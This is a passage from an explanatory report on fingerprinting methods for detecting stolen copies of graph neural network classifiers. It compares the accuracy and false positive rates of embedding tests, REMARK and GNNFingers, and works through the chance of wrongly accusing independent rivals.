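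In later tests, the method rarely flagged independent models, but the share of copies it caught varied. Zhang and colleagues found it 100% accurate on six datasets and four architectures when they had embeddings. Zhao and colleagues ran the released code on surrogates from their benchmark and found that it caught 74.0% of them and wrongly flagged 0.4% of independent models. The difference may come from the attacks. Waheed and colleagues tested surrogates that imitate embeddings, and they warn that the method could miss copies with low fidelity.

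It also needs access to embeddings, which a rival's public service may not provide. Zhang and colleagues designed REMARK to work with class scores as well. REMARK attaches a small, specially built graph to an input and compares the model's outputs with and without that graph. Using class scores alone, it was about 99% accurate on average, compared with 95% to 98% for an earlier method, GNNFingers. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested GNNFingers on a different task, predicting the properties of molecules, and it did much worse. With very few example models to learn from, its AUC was 0.608, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. How well fingerprints work therefore seems to depend heavily on how many known copies and independent models the verifier can train.

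### What this means for an honest rival

An embedding test is unlikely to mistake a company's classifier for a stolen copy if the company trained it independently on a neighbouring community. That classifier would differ from the target in both its random starting weights and its training data, whereas the independent models in the main test differed only in starting weights and sometimes architecture. The evidence for models trained on separate data is thinner, though. It consists of the t-SNE maps, and Waheed and colleagues do not describe the separate parts as different communities.

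Even a low error rate matters if owners accuse many rivals. Suppose 10 out of 100 accused models are stolen. With the benchmark's error rates, the test would catch about seven of them and have a less than 50% chance of wrongly accusing any honest rival, so about 95% of its positive results would be correct. With the 3.4% false positive rate from Photo and no missed copies, it would catch all ten but also accuse about three honest rivals, so only 77% of its positive results would be correct.

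The same fingerprint test should also clear a rival who used Attack-3 with true labels and no queries, since nothing in the rival's model was derived from the owner's.
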